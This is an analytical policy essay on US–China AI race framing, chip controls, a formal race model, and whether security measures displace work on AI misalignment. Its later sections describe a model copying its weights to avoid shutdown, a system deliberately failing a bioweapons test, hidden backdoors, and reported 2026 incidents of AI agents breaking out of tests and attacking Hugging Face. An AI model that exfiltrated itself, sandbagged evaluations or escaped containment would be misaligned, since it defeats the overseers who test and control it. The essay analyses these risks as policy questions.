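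The controls may do more to slow China, but how much more depends on how easily Chinese companies can smuggle chips or rent them. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three people with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that a House committee had earlier concluded that the Chinese company DeepSeek used restricted Nvidia chips to develop its model. Better tracking and limits on renting would make these routes harder. They would not stop distillation, which copies a model's behaviour from its answers, although a Chinese company would still need chips to train and run the copy.

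Slower Chinese progress could help safety if American companies used the time to be more careful, but the bills don't require them to. The controls might also make Beijing race harder.

Chip tracking matters more directly to people worried about catastrophic AI. Rehman (2026) wants the inspections to resemble nuclear ones. Her post, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk. The act allows "periodic" audits, and she argues that auditors must come at random or at short notice, or the owners can move the chips first. She also complains that some of the deadlines are longer than the time she expects before very powerful AI arrives. Rehman has no legal training and speaks for no organisation, but the comparison with nuclear inspections is useful because governments would also need to monitor chips to enforce a pause in AI development.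 The act is much narrower than that kind of monitoring. It is meant to find diverted American chips, not dangerous training runs, and it would give nobody the right to inspect an American laboratory.

The coalition on chips has not carried over to rules for developers. Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the Frontier Act in July 2026. It would require audits and transparency reports from the developers of the most advanced models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). By the end of November, Trahan was rewriting the bill to be stricter and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The closest thing to an AI safety rule in the House's July defence bill was a programme for reporting AI accidents and vulnerabilities only in the Defense Department's own systems.

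Republicans respond differently to chip controls and audits partly because the two burden different companies. Chip controls fall on Nvidia and its suppliers and customers abroad, while an audit would fall on the American AI companies that many Republicans hope will beat China. A Republican can therefore vote for chip controls and oppose audits without contradicting himself, and cite China as the reason for both.

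## Whether the framing speeds up the race between the two countries

Talk of China can win votes for chip controls, but critics say it also pushes both countries to build AI faster and less carefully. The evidence partly supports them. The racing argument delayed at least one American safety measure in 2026. But there is little sign that China's government is racing to build superhuman AI, and it seems to react more to chip controls than to speeches. Those who want a large American lead also make a serious argument that a country far ahead of its rivals has room to be careful, and a well-known mathematical model of an AI race supports this.

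### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*.

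A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team doesn't care who wins if *e* = 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, and each knows the other's. The leader can take precautions up to the point where the trailing team would find it worthwhile to cut its own safety and overtake. That point is the lead, 0.4, divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

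- With enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8, and the chance of disaster is 20 percent. To overtake, the trailing team would have to cut its own safety below 0.4, so winning would be worth at most 0.4 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.8 × (1 − 0.5), which is also 0.4, so it gains nothing by overtaking.
- With enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.4 ÷ 1 = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. Neither team has become any better at building AI. They only dislike each other more.
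- With enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.2 instead of 0.4, the chance of disaster is 80 percent.

The table below uses formulas from Armstrong and colleagues that average over all the capabilities the teams might have. Capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and *µ*. A higher *µ* means skill matters more and risk-taking less.

| Race | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability | If each team knows only its own | If everybody knows everybody's |
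|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, *µ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, *µ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1, *µ* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In every row of the table, the race is more dangerous when teams know their own position or everybody's, because a team that knows it is behind, or only just ahead, has a reason to take more risks. Which kind of knowledge is worse depends on the other conditions. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering the risk by building trust between nations, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

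Describing China as an enemy might raise enmity, and warning that China has almost caught up might shrink the lead Americans think they have. In this model, either change would reduce the leading country's safety, and if the warning were exaggerated, the country would give up that safety unnecessarily. But the model doesn't include speeches or campaigns, so it cannot show that talk has these effects.

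It also leaves out laws, treaties and theft, and assumes that the contest ends once someone builds the first powerful AI. A test that every American company had to pass would stop them from undercutting one another on safety, which the teams in the model are free to do. That matters because much of the racing is domestic. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that the race to human-level AI was "being run between U.S. companies". If they are right, better relations with Beijing would remove only one of several competitors.

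### The case that talk feeds the race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the dangers of talking about a race from the dangers of racing, such as the incentive to cut corners. They accepted that the talk partly reflected real changes, including China's announcement that it aimed to lead the world in AI.

Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in a 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. Rendall and colleagues quote his claim that the story of China racing to superintelligence to dominate the world was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Despite the title, he does not deny that the two countries compete, and Amadori and colleagues quote him conceding that AI might one day let a leader keep its advantage indefinitely.

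Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a paper its author co-wrote, traces the race framing to 2017, when China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That year, Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese companies pull ahead. In 2024, opponents of a California bill to require safety tests before release ran a website, paid for by Andreessen Horowitz, warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

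This history shows that companies had something to gain from the story, but the story could still be true, since a company can profit from a true warning. China's 2017 plan also came before most of the American alarm, so the United States did not start the race alone.

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) explain how talk of a race might create one. When one country invests heavily because it believes it is in a race, the other sees a threat and invests too, and each round of spending looks like proof that the race was real. International relations scholars call this a security dilemma, in which steps a state takes to defend itself look aggressive to its rival and leave both less safe.

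Abiri is more concerned with how the framing affects domestic laws. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that gaining even a month in the race does more for national security than preventing any danger through oversight. An official who believes this would have to reject even a cheap and effective safety rule if it caused a short delay. Abiri argues that the same reasoning holds back regulation in both China and the United States and reduces international agreements to statements of principle.

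### Whether the talk changes American policy

The clearest case came in May 2026. The White House had prepared its order on the voluntary sharing of new models with the government because officials worried about what powerful systems such as Anthropic's unreleased Mythos could do to cybersecurity, according to Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026). The White House called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony, Lawfare reported. Trump said the order might "get in the way of that lead" over China.

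Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks had spoken with Trump between the previous evening and that morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). What they told him is not public, and two of them run companies the order would have covered, so Trump's stated reason may not have been the only one. Concern about security had led to the order, and the racing argument delayed it by only 12 days, until the White House released a version on 2 June.

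A statement by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth is more worrying for people who fear losing control of AI. While ordering the military to adopt AI across a range of systems, he said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Arbel and Tokson quote this as an example of racing logic. Hegseth accepted that the systems might not do what people intend and decided that delay was worse, which in the model means choosing a lower *s*.

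Invoking China has not been enough to get AI measures through Congress, although Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The Senate removed the moratorium on state AI laws despite Ted Cruz's warnings about Beijing, and the first bill to limit chip sales failed in 2025 even though its sponsors talked about China constantly. Trump then approved sales of the H200, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that Washington has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race. Voters don't seem easy to persuade either, since the nationalist article in GovAI's 2018 experiment barely changed readers' opinions.

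Talk of a race therefore seems to matter most where a few people can decide quickly, as in the White House or the Pentagon. A president can postpone an order after a few phone calls, but a law has to get past governors, committees and rival companies, many of whom have motives unrelated to the race.

### How far China is racing

People who disagree about whether the race is real often mean different races. China and the United States plainly compete over AI products, chips and military uses. Huawei, for example, has bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government, and Washington has scrambled to make a counteroffer. The dispute is about whether Beijing is trying to be first to AGI or superintelligence, because only winning that race would bring a large enough advantage to justify dropping safeguards.

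Most public evidence suggests that China is not racing to build AGI. Its main blueprint for AI, the AI+ Initiative, concentrates on spreading AI through industry and does not mention AGI. The Five-Year Plan published in March 2026 includes only a pledge to "explore development paths" for AGI. Transformer reports that the government has made no concerted effort to bring computing power under central control, which a state project to build AGI would need. Rendall and colleagues add that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race.

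Some Chinese companies have larger ambitions. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they are pursuing AGI, but they have far less money for it than their American competitors. When Transformer compared Zhipu with OpenAI, Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, including its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Several prominent Chinese scientists also doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI and think an AI system would need a body that can act in the physical world.

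These sources are less independent than they look. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote or co-wrote three of the works that make the case, and Rendall and colleagues also rely on him. Transformer's article includes others who study Chinese policy, such as Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. The article's criticism of the race story also runs against the interests of its main funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which paid for some of the research groups that shaped the Biden administration's chip controls. But all of this evidence is public, and a secret government project would not appear in a Five-Year Plan.

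China may also be holding back because it lacks the means to race. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that staking everything on computing power would make little sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer advanced chips and less capital. If so, American chip controls are part of the reason China isn't racing for AGI, and supporters of the controls could cite the same evidence to argue that they work.

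By March 2026, Americans had been warning of a race with China for almost nine years, but the Chinese government still had not made AGI a national priority. If talk of a race is self-fulfilling, its effect on Beijing is either weak or slow to appear. Rendall and colleagues make the claim more cautiously, saying that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold.

### How Beijing reacts

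China's reactions are easier to trace to American actions than to American rhetoric. Xi Jinping has spent heavily to make China self-sufficient in every layer of AI technology, and Beijing has avoided buying the H200 in order to develop its own chip industry, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. China has also learned to retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, the metals used in precision-guided missiles and drones. These are reactions to the denial argument being put into practice, since a country that cannot rely on buying chips has good reason to make its own.

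The race framing may still weaken the people in China who want caution. The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, around the time of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which Samm Sacks attended. The plan opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant at the conference said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single remark, but the effect is plausible, because American advocates of safety rules face the same difficulty when someone asks what China is doing.

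### The case that a lead buys safety

Supporters of an American lead think the two countries would compete however the issue was framed. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wrote that a country with sole possession of superintelligence might overwhelm others as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. They do not simply favor racing, since they also warned that officials might risk losing control of AI. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive if AI began to improve itself rapidly.

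Anthropic's Dario Amodei has argued for a democratic lead in AI for longer than most. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed that a coalition of democracies develop AI quickly and restrict their rivals' access to chips, then offer the benefits to countries that joined them. After DeepSeek's success in January 2025, he wrote that export controls had become "even more existentially important" than a week earlier (quoted in a ChinaTalk interview). Anthropic has since published two scenarios for 2028, arguing that democracies have a large advantage in computing power and mainly need to avoid squandering it. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic, told a Senate committee that advanced chips and chipmaking tools were the most significant factor within American control that could let China close the gap. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would gain commercially from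 the controls it recommends.

The racing model gives this argument some support. In the model, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, so a leader that is twice as far ahead can be twice as careful, up to the maximum. Very close races are the most dangerous. Anyone who uses the model to argue against hostile talk also has to accept this result.

Theft and copying matter for the same reason. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, Chinese developers are about six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them closely. The newsletter calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind a leader. Drafting includes distillation, stolen secrets, published research and low-cost versions of training methods that American laboratories have already proven. On these figures,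 it cuts the American lead roughly in half. In the model, when enmity is high, that also halves the precautions the leader can take.

If Chinese developers depend on American models, that is a better argument for guarding American laboratories than for removing rules, because a rule that delayed American releases would delay Chinese developers as well. ChinaTalk estimates that learning from American models puts China about six months ahead of where it would otherwise be. If American laboratories spent an extra six months testing each model before release, Chinese laboratories would have about six months' less progress to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power or on automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably regulate without an agreement with Beijing. The estimates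 are rough, and Chinese laboratories might find other ways to advance, but the conclusion contradicts the racing argument.

Arbel and Tokson draw a different lesson from the same habit of following, arguing that when the leader speeds up, its rivals often speed up in response. OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and disclosed little about how it worked. Seeing that the approach succeeded was enough for others to pursue it, and DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Better security would not have prevented that. Arbel and Tokson accept that countries have kept leads for decades in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, where an advantage rests on factories and experience. That suggests that controls on chipmaking equipment can preserve a lead for longer than secrecy about AI methods.

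The size of the American lead is unclear. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that the Chinese models launched around Lunar New Year performed within a few percent of the best American ones, at about a tenth of the price. A gap of a few percent on tests and a gap of six months can both be accurate, because they measure different things. But they give different impressions of how much time there is to be careful, and advocates on each side can choose the figure that suits them.

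A lead also improves safety only if the leading country uses it to reduce risks. In the model this happens automatically, because a team that is sure to win has no reason to take further risks. Trump, however, treated the lead as something to protect when he postponed the May order. Rendall and colleagues also warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator in the United States.

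### Calls to slow down that include China

In September 2026, Amodei tried to combine a lead with caution. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models, so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, describes the plan's three stages: independent evaluators would work inside AI companies, then laboratories in the United States and other democracies would coordinate, and eventually some international coordination would include China. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support.

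The essay also asked Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to crack down on smuggling, rented foreign data centres and unauthorised distillation. NDTV reports that Amodei wanted the democracies' lead to be "as large as possible". ChinaTalk's estimates would support this plan, since the United States would use up some of its lead while making it harder for China to follow.

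Trump rejected the slowdown that Amodei proposed and declared that whoever wins AI wins. Two days after Amodei's essay appeared, Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry had condemned it. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system" (quoted by Alberto). Beijing thus responded to a safety proposal that included the denial argument much as it would have responded to a proposal to win the race.

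Safety advocates have contributed in other ways to the policies that Beijing resents. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the Biden administration's export controls grew partly out of "compute governance", the idea that governments can govern AI by controlling the computing power it needs. Transformer names Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford, among the people whose work led to the controls. Security measures inside American laboratories, by contrast, don't deny China anything it has a right to. Beijing may dislike being accused of theft, but better security at an American company gives it little reason to speed up its own AI programme.

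The words that advocates use to promote such measures could still raise hostility. Suppose a campaign about Chinese spies improved security enough to increase the American lead by 20 percent, but also made Americans and Chinese 50 percent more hostile to each other. The leader's safety in the model would fall by a fifth (1.2 ÷ 1.5 = 0.8). These figures are only an illustration, because nobody has measured either effect, but promoting a security measure in this way could extend the American lead and still make the race more dangerous.

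Politicians can also be attacked for leaving China out of the list of threats. In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, called for international cooperation on AI rules at an event on Capitol Hill with two Chinese scientists. According to Transformer, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials, and the head of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, said lawmakers like him were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign.

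Beijing's anger at Amodei's essay evidently did not prevent official talks, at least while both presidents wanted them. The two governments announced their AI dialogue less than two weeks later.

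## Whether security measures crowd out work on misalignment

A campaign about spies and hackers could win rules that do nothing to keep AI systems under their developers' control. Since 2025 American officials have done more about hacking than about misalignment. But security measures did not displace the one federal duty that covered loss of control. Trump revoked it on his first day in office as part of a drive against regulation, more than 16 months before the cyber review that partly replaced it.

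### Which measures need an enemy

Advocates can point to a foreign enemy to defend measures such as guarding model weights, testing for hacking and weapons skills, screening customers and reporting incidents. It is harder to defend alignment research (the study of how to prevent misalignment) that way, or tests for deception and loss of control, or rules that would stop a company from training a more capable system until it had shown it could control the last one. These measures address dangers that can arise without any foreign involvement. Rules that restrict training also conflict with the argument that the United States must stay ahead of China in AI.

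| Measure | Use against spies, terrorists and hackers | Use against a misaligned system |
|---|---|---|
| Guarding model weights | Prevents theft of the whole system | Makes it harder for the system to copy itself out |
| Testing for hacking and weapons skills | Shows what an attacker could do with the system | Shows how much harm the system could do, but not whether it would |
| Screening customers | Keeps dangerous buyers away | Very little, since it could misbehave for any customer |
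| Reporting incidents | Warns other targets of an attack | Useful if developers must report what their own systems did |
| Alignment research | Some, if it makes systems harder to manipulate | Deals with the cause |
| Testing for deception and loss of control | Reveals whether a system hides its skills from weapons testers | Looks for the danger directly |
| Conditions on training more capable systems | Gives laboratories time to improve security | Keeps developers from building what they cannot control |

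Security and misalignment work overlap most in protecting model weights. A model trying to avoid a shutdown might copy its weights to computers its developer doesn't control, and a thief has to do the same. Limiting outgoing data slows down both. If the weights fill two terabytes and the servers holding them can send out only 10 gigabytes a day, either the model or the thief would need 200 days to make a full copy.

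Security measures protect a lab less well against its own models than against a spy. The lab can refuse a spy a login, but if it uses its models to write code and run experiments, it has to give them access to its computers. An agent with a network connection can also do damage without moving its weights off those computers.

Weapons tests overlap with tests for misalignment in a different way. They measure what a system can do on request, while a test for loss of control has to measure what it does without being asked. If a weapons test shows that a system is bad at hacking, that is also fair evidence that it cannot break out. Once a system is good at hacking, testers also need to know how it behaves. They can study this using the same access to unreleased models, the same secure computers and many of the same staff, so the extra cost is modest.

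Even someone who cares only about bioweapons has a reason to want tests for deception. A system that recognises a bioweapons test could do badly on purpose, and the testers would wrongly clear it. Hawley and Blumenthal put weaponisation and "scheming" in the same testing programme, and the risk of a faked result is probably the easiest way to explain to a China hawk why both belong there.

### Two renamed institutes

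In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or free speech. The institute continued to work on misalignment, including loss of control, and in July 2025 it announced a fund of about £15 million for alignment research.

The American institute's work changed more. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into CAISI and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. He also wanted it to look for hidden malicious behaviour in AI systems, but raised this concern only about systems from foreign adversaries. Testing a Chinese model for a planted backdoor takes much the same skill as testing an American one for deception, because in both cases the tester is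 looking for behaviour that the system hides until the right moment.

CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. According to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre has stopped publishing its findings on the safety of AI systems. The administration recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political interference, while others think the change could bring the centre more prominence and money.

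Some crowding out is plausible, because a centre with $10 million that has to cover hacking, bioweapons and foreign models has little left for misalignment. Money seems to matter more than the word "security", since Britain's institute has that word in its name and still funds alignment research. But the comparison is rough, because Britain has fewer leading AI companies to lobby against its institute.

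### From the Action Plan to a classified review

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported some research that would help with misalignment, for military reasons. It recommended work on controlling AI systems and on interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its answers). Officials argued that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other fields where lives are at stake. The plan also called for better evaluations. A hearing paper from the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (2026) notes that this matched an earlier House report released by Ted Lieu and others. But the plan only made recommendations, had no budget, and did not require companies to test for misalignment.

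The testing order that Trump postponed in May 2026 and signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is narrower. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the review covers, using a classified benchmark of their cyber capabilities. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", and may choose those partners together with officials. The order does not mention alignment, deception, loss of control or even biological weapons, and it rules out any compulsory licence.

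Officials had considered going further. According to Tech Policy Press, some had publicly compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. *White House postpones executive order on AI* (Gold and Holmes, 2026) reports that one version of the plan gave the government up to 90 days with a model, while some companies wanted about 14. It also reports that the government's standards institute announced in early May that major companies would share unreleased models for national security and public safety tests. The announcement later disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. The public safety tests could have covered loss of control, but it is unclear whether the agreements ended or only the web page was removed.

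Trump's worry about the lead over China probably did not keep misalignment out of the executive order on AI. The signed text is nearly identical to the draft that leaked the day after he postponed the order, according to *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026).

The security framing may even have made the review possible, by giving the administration a reason to test models without taking up its predecessor's cause. The administration had come into office dismissing AI safety policies. A former federal official quoted in CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* said that its early tone had been "no institution of guardrails", and that it had no better word than "guardrails" for what it now wanted to do.

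Nobody outside the government can check whether the tests now include misalignment. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that officials completed the detailed framework in August but did not publish it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that in November the administration declined to give key documents to the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, despite an agreement reached after a lawsuit.

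People with knowledge of the framework told Axios that open-source models are exempt and that company employees face limits on using a new model during the 30-day review, according to Blaze Media's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026). If this account is right, officials may have unintentionally reduced one risk of losing control of a misaligned model, because a laboratory's own staff may give a new model wide access to the laboratory's computers.

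The government has also used its security powers on American developers more forcefully than the voluntary order suggests. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that in the eight weeks after that order, an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a limited group of users for two weeks. Officials could use such powers against a model that had escaped its developer's control. De Mooy proposes that they publish the thresholds that trigger a review and keep only the test methods secret, as the government has long done with encryption. If the published thresholds covered only hacking skills, people could at least see that they left out loss of control.

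### The September accord

The accord that Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI covers misalignment. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its terms. Each company promised to monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of its models during both training and deployment, and to ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Each also promised to have an internal team check these controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee them.

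The companies' examples for this monitoring were cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, almost the same list Lutnick gave CAISI in 2025. A system that quietly sabotaged its developer's safety research would fit none of these categories, although the wording "areas like" leaves room for others.

None of the terms are compulsory. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised them as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or test method, though they promised to meet regularly to set standards. They also accepted that it might make sense to turn the steps into law as the technology develops.

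Auditors would also struggle to check alignment. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, said it is very hard to be sure test results mean much outside the settings tested. Evaluators may have conflicts of interest with the companies they assess. A promise to monitor alignment therefore commits a company to less than a promise to secure its model weights, because outsiders can more easily check whether security measures are in place.

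Trump signed another order the same day, telling agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. If the government uses the phrase for all AI, a bill to restrict superintelligence will need a new term or a careful definition.

| Document or body | Mention of misalignment | Money for it | Legal duty on companies |
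|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, October 2023 (revoked January 2025) | Yes, as evading human control through deception | Partly, through the AI Safety Institute | Yes, to report test results |
| British AI Security Institute, from February 2025 | Yes, in its research | Yes, a fund of about £15 million | None |
| CAISI, from June 2025 | Not among the main risks Lutnick named | None set aside | None |
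| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Indirect, as research on control and interpretability | None of its own | None |
| Testing order, June 2026 | No | None | None |
| Accord, September 2026 | Yes, as "alignment" | The companies' own | None |

### Whether the 2026 break-ins changed the argument

In July 2026 OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, and in September Anthropic disclosed a hacking incident that CBS News called the fourth of its kind. People who think the security framing neglects misalignment now face a good reply, which is that a break-in is a security breach and does the same damage whether a spy or an AI agent commits it. Governments already have laws, agencies and budgets for break-ins, so loss of control no longer needs a separate campaign.

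Abiri treated uncontrollable AI as a national security threat in 2025, before the incidents, using the division into near-, medium- and long-term dangers from Dario Amodei's 2023 testimony to a Senate subcommittee.

Some officials did respond in these terms, including the members of Congress who proposed giving the Department of Homeland Security shutdown powers. The accord's clause on unintended hacking describes almost exactly what the agents had done, and the June order, issued before the attack, has no similar clause. The timing suggests that the incidents influenced the accord, though the companies that signed it may have wanted the clause as much as the White House did. OpenAI and Anthropic had already said after the incidents that they would work more with outside evaluators.

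Conservative media also began to treat the two dangers as one. Blaze Media described the cyber review as rules to stop "rogue AI", and The Western Journal presented the accord as protection against AI "going rogue". But Blaze Media also argued that the only way to counter Chinese AI was to develop American AI faster, so fear of rogue AI did not displace the argument for racing China.

The rest of the federal response still assumes a human attacker. The June order tells the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting "anyone who utilizes AI" to break into a computer, including people who use AI agents to do it. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so prosecutors would have had no such person to charge unless they blamed the developer. A government review shortly before release would also have come too late, because the models broke out while OpenAI was testing them. When the Associated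 Press asked in November about CAISSI's troubles, the White House said that Trump had asked his science advisers for a report on risks, and promised "continued U.S. leadership".

The accord also covers only the part of misalignment that looks like hacking. A system can stay out of other people's computers for months and still have goals its developers didn't intend. Officials who think of the problem as break-ins will probably ask for stronger barriers. Barriers are useful but can fail, as they did in a test environment that OpenAI had thought was secure.

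### The charge that "safety" lost its meaning

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of the technology industry, make a related complaint in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They argue that AI companies and AI safety groups have used a supposed arms race with China, and talk of extinction, to replace established safety engineering with weaker ideas of their own.

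In established practice, elected representatives, regulators and experts decide how much risk people should bear from a system. Engineers must then show, in a document called a safety case, that the system stays within that limit in a specific use. AI companies, by contrast, set their own limits. Khlaaf and Myers West object that a company may promise that its model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe" without giving a probability or defining a catastrophe.

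They blame alignment research for part of the confusion. Once "safety" came to mean whether a model has good intentions, they argue, politicians could dismiss it. Vice President Vance said that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" but by building things such as reliable power plants, yet safety engineering is what makes power plants reliable. They argue that speculation about misalignment helped to crowd out ordinary engineering, and that the American military is now adopting unreliable systems as a result. Their paper therefore does not show that security measures crowd out work on misalignment.

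The evidence on misalignment is weak by their standard. The strictest engineering level they cite allows a safety system to fail between 0.001 and 0.01 percent of the times it is needed. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 0.01 percent, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure (3 ÷ 0.0001). Those trials would still prove little about a model that could tell a test from real use.

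A researcher who works on misalignment could object that a safety case needs a defined use, which a general-purpose agent doesn't have. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested and weren't yet working for a customer. The paper also called the idea that AI systems would act autonomously speculative, which is harder to defend after the incidents of 2026. Not all AI safety groups favour a race, either. MIRI, for instance, backs compulsory testing because it fears extinction. The complaint fits the accord better, because under it the companies monitor themselves, choose their auditors and write the standards, and the public has no say in how much risk is acceptable.

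### What officials dropped and what they never adopted

Strictly speaking, security crowds out work on misalignment only when officials drop an existing measure and a security measure takes its place. Biden's 2023 order is the main possible case. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026) explains that Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the most capable systems share their safety test results with the government. The order defined those systems by dangers that included weapons, cyberattacks and the evasion of human control. Trump revoked it to remove burdens on industry, and the security review he adopted in 2026 restored a voluntary version of the testing, limited to cyber capabilities.

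Biden's order also shows that a security law can cover misalignment, since it rested on a national defence statute. Whether a security measure covers loss of control depends on how its drafters define the danger.

The American institute's new remit is closer to a real case of security displacing work on misalignment. Its staff, money and access to companies' models moved from safety to security and standards. But the institute never had the power to require tests, so the country lost a small research programme, not any binding rules.

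Compulsory licensing and conditions on training never got far enough for security measures to displace them. Officials floated an "FDA for AI" and then ruled it out in writing. No federal law has required a developer to prove that it can control one system before training the next, even though large majorities in both parties tell pollsters they want AI kept under control. The racing argument, industry lobbying and the difficulty of testing for control explain the lack of such requirements better than competition from cyber rules does.

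Advocates can also leave misalignment out before officials can reject it. Most Republicans in the May 2026 poll for Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted safeguards against uncontrolled AI agents. But the group's letter to the White House that week asked for tests of cyberattack and weapons risks, with federal contracts depending on security reviews. Rocco's summary of the letter does not mention loss of control. The group may have judged that a narrower request had a better chance. But when Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservative leaders urged Trump to sign the testing order, they asked for more government oversight of "potentially dangerous" frontier models, according to Gizmodo. That phrase is broader and does not depend on a foreign enemy.
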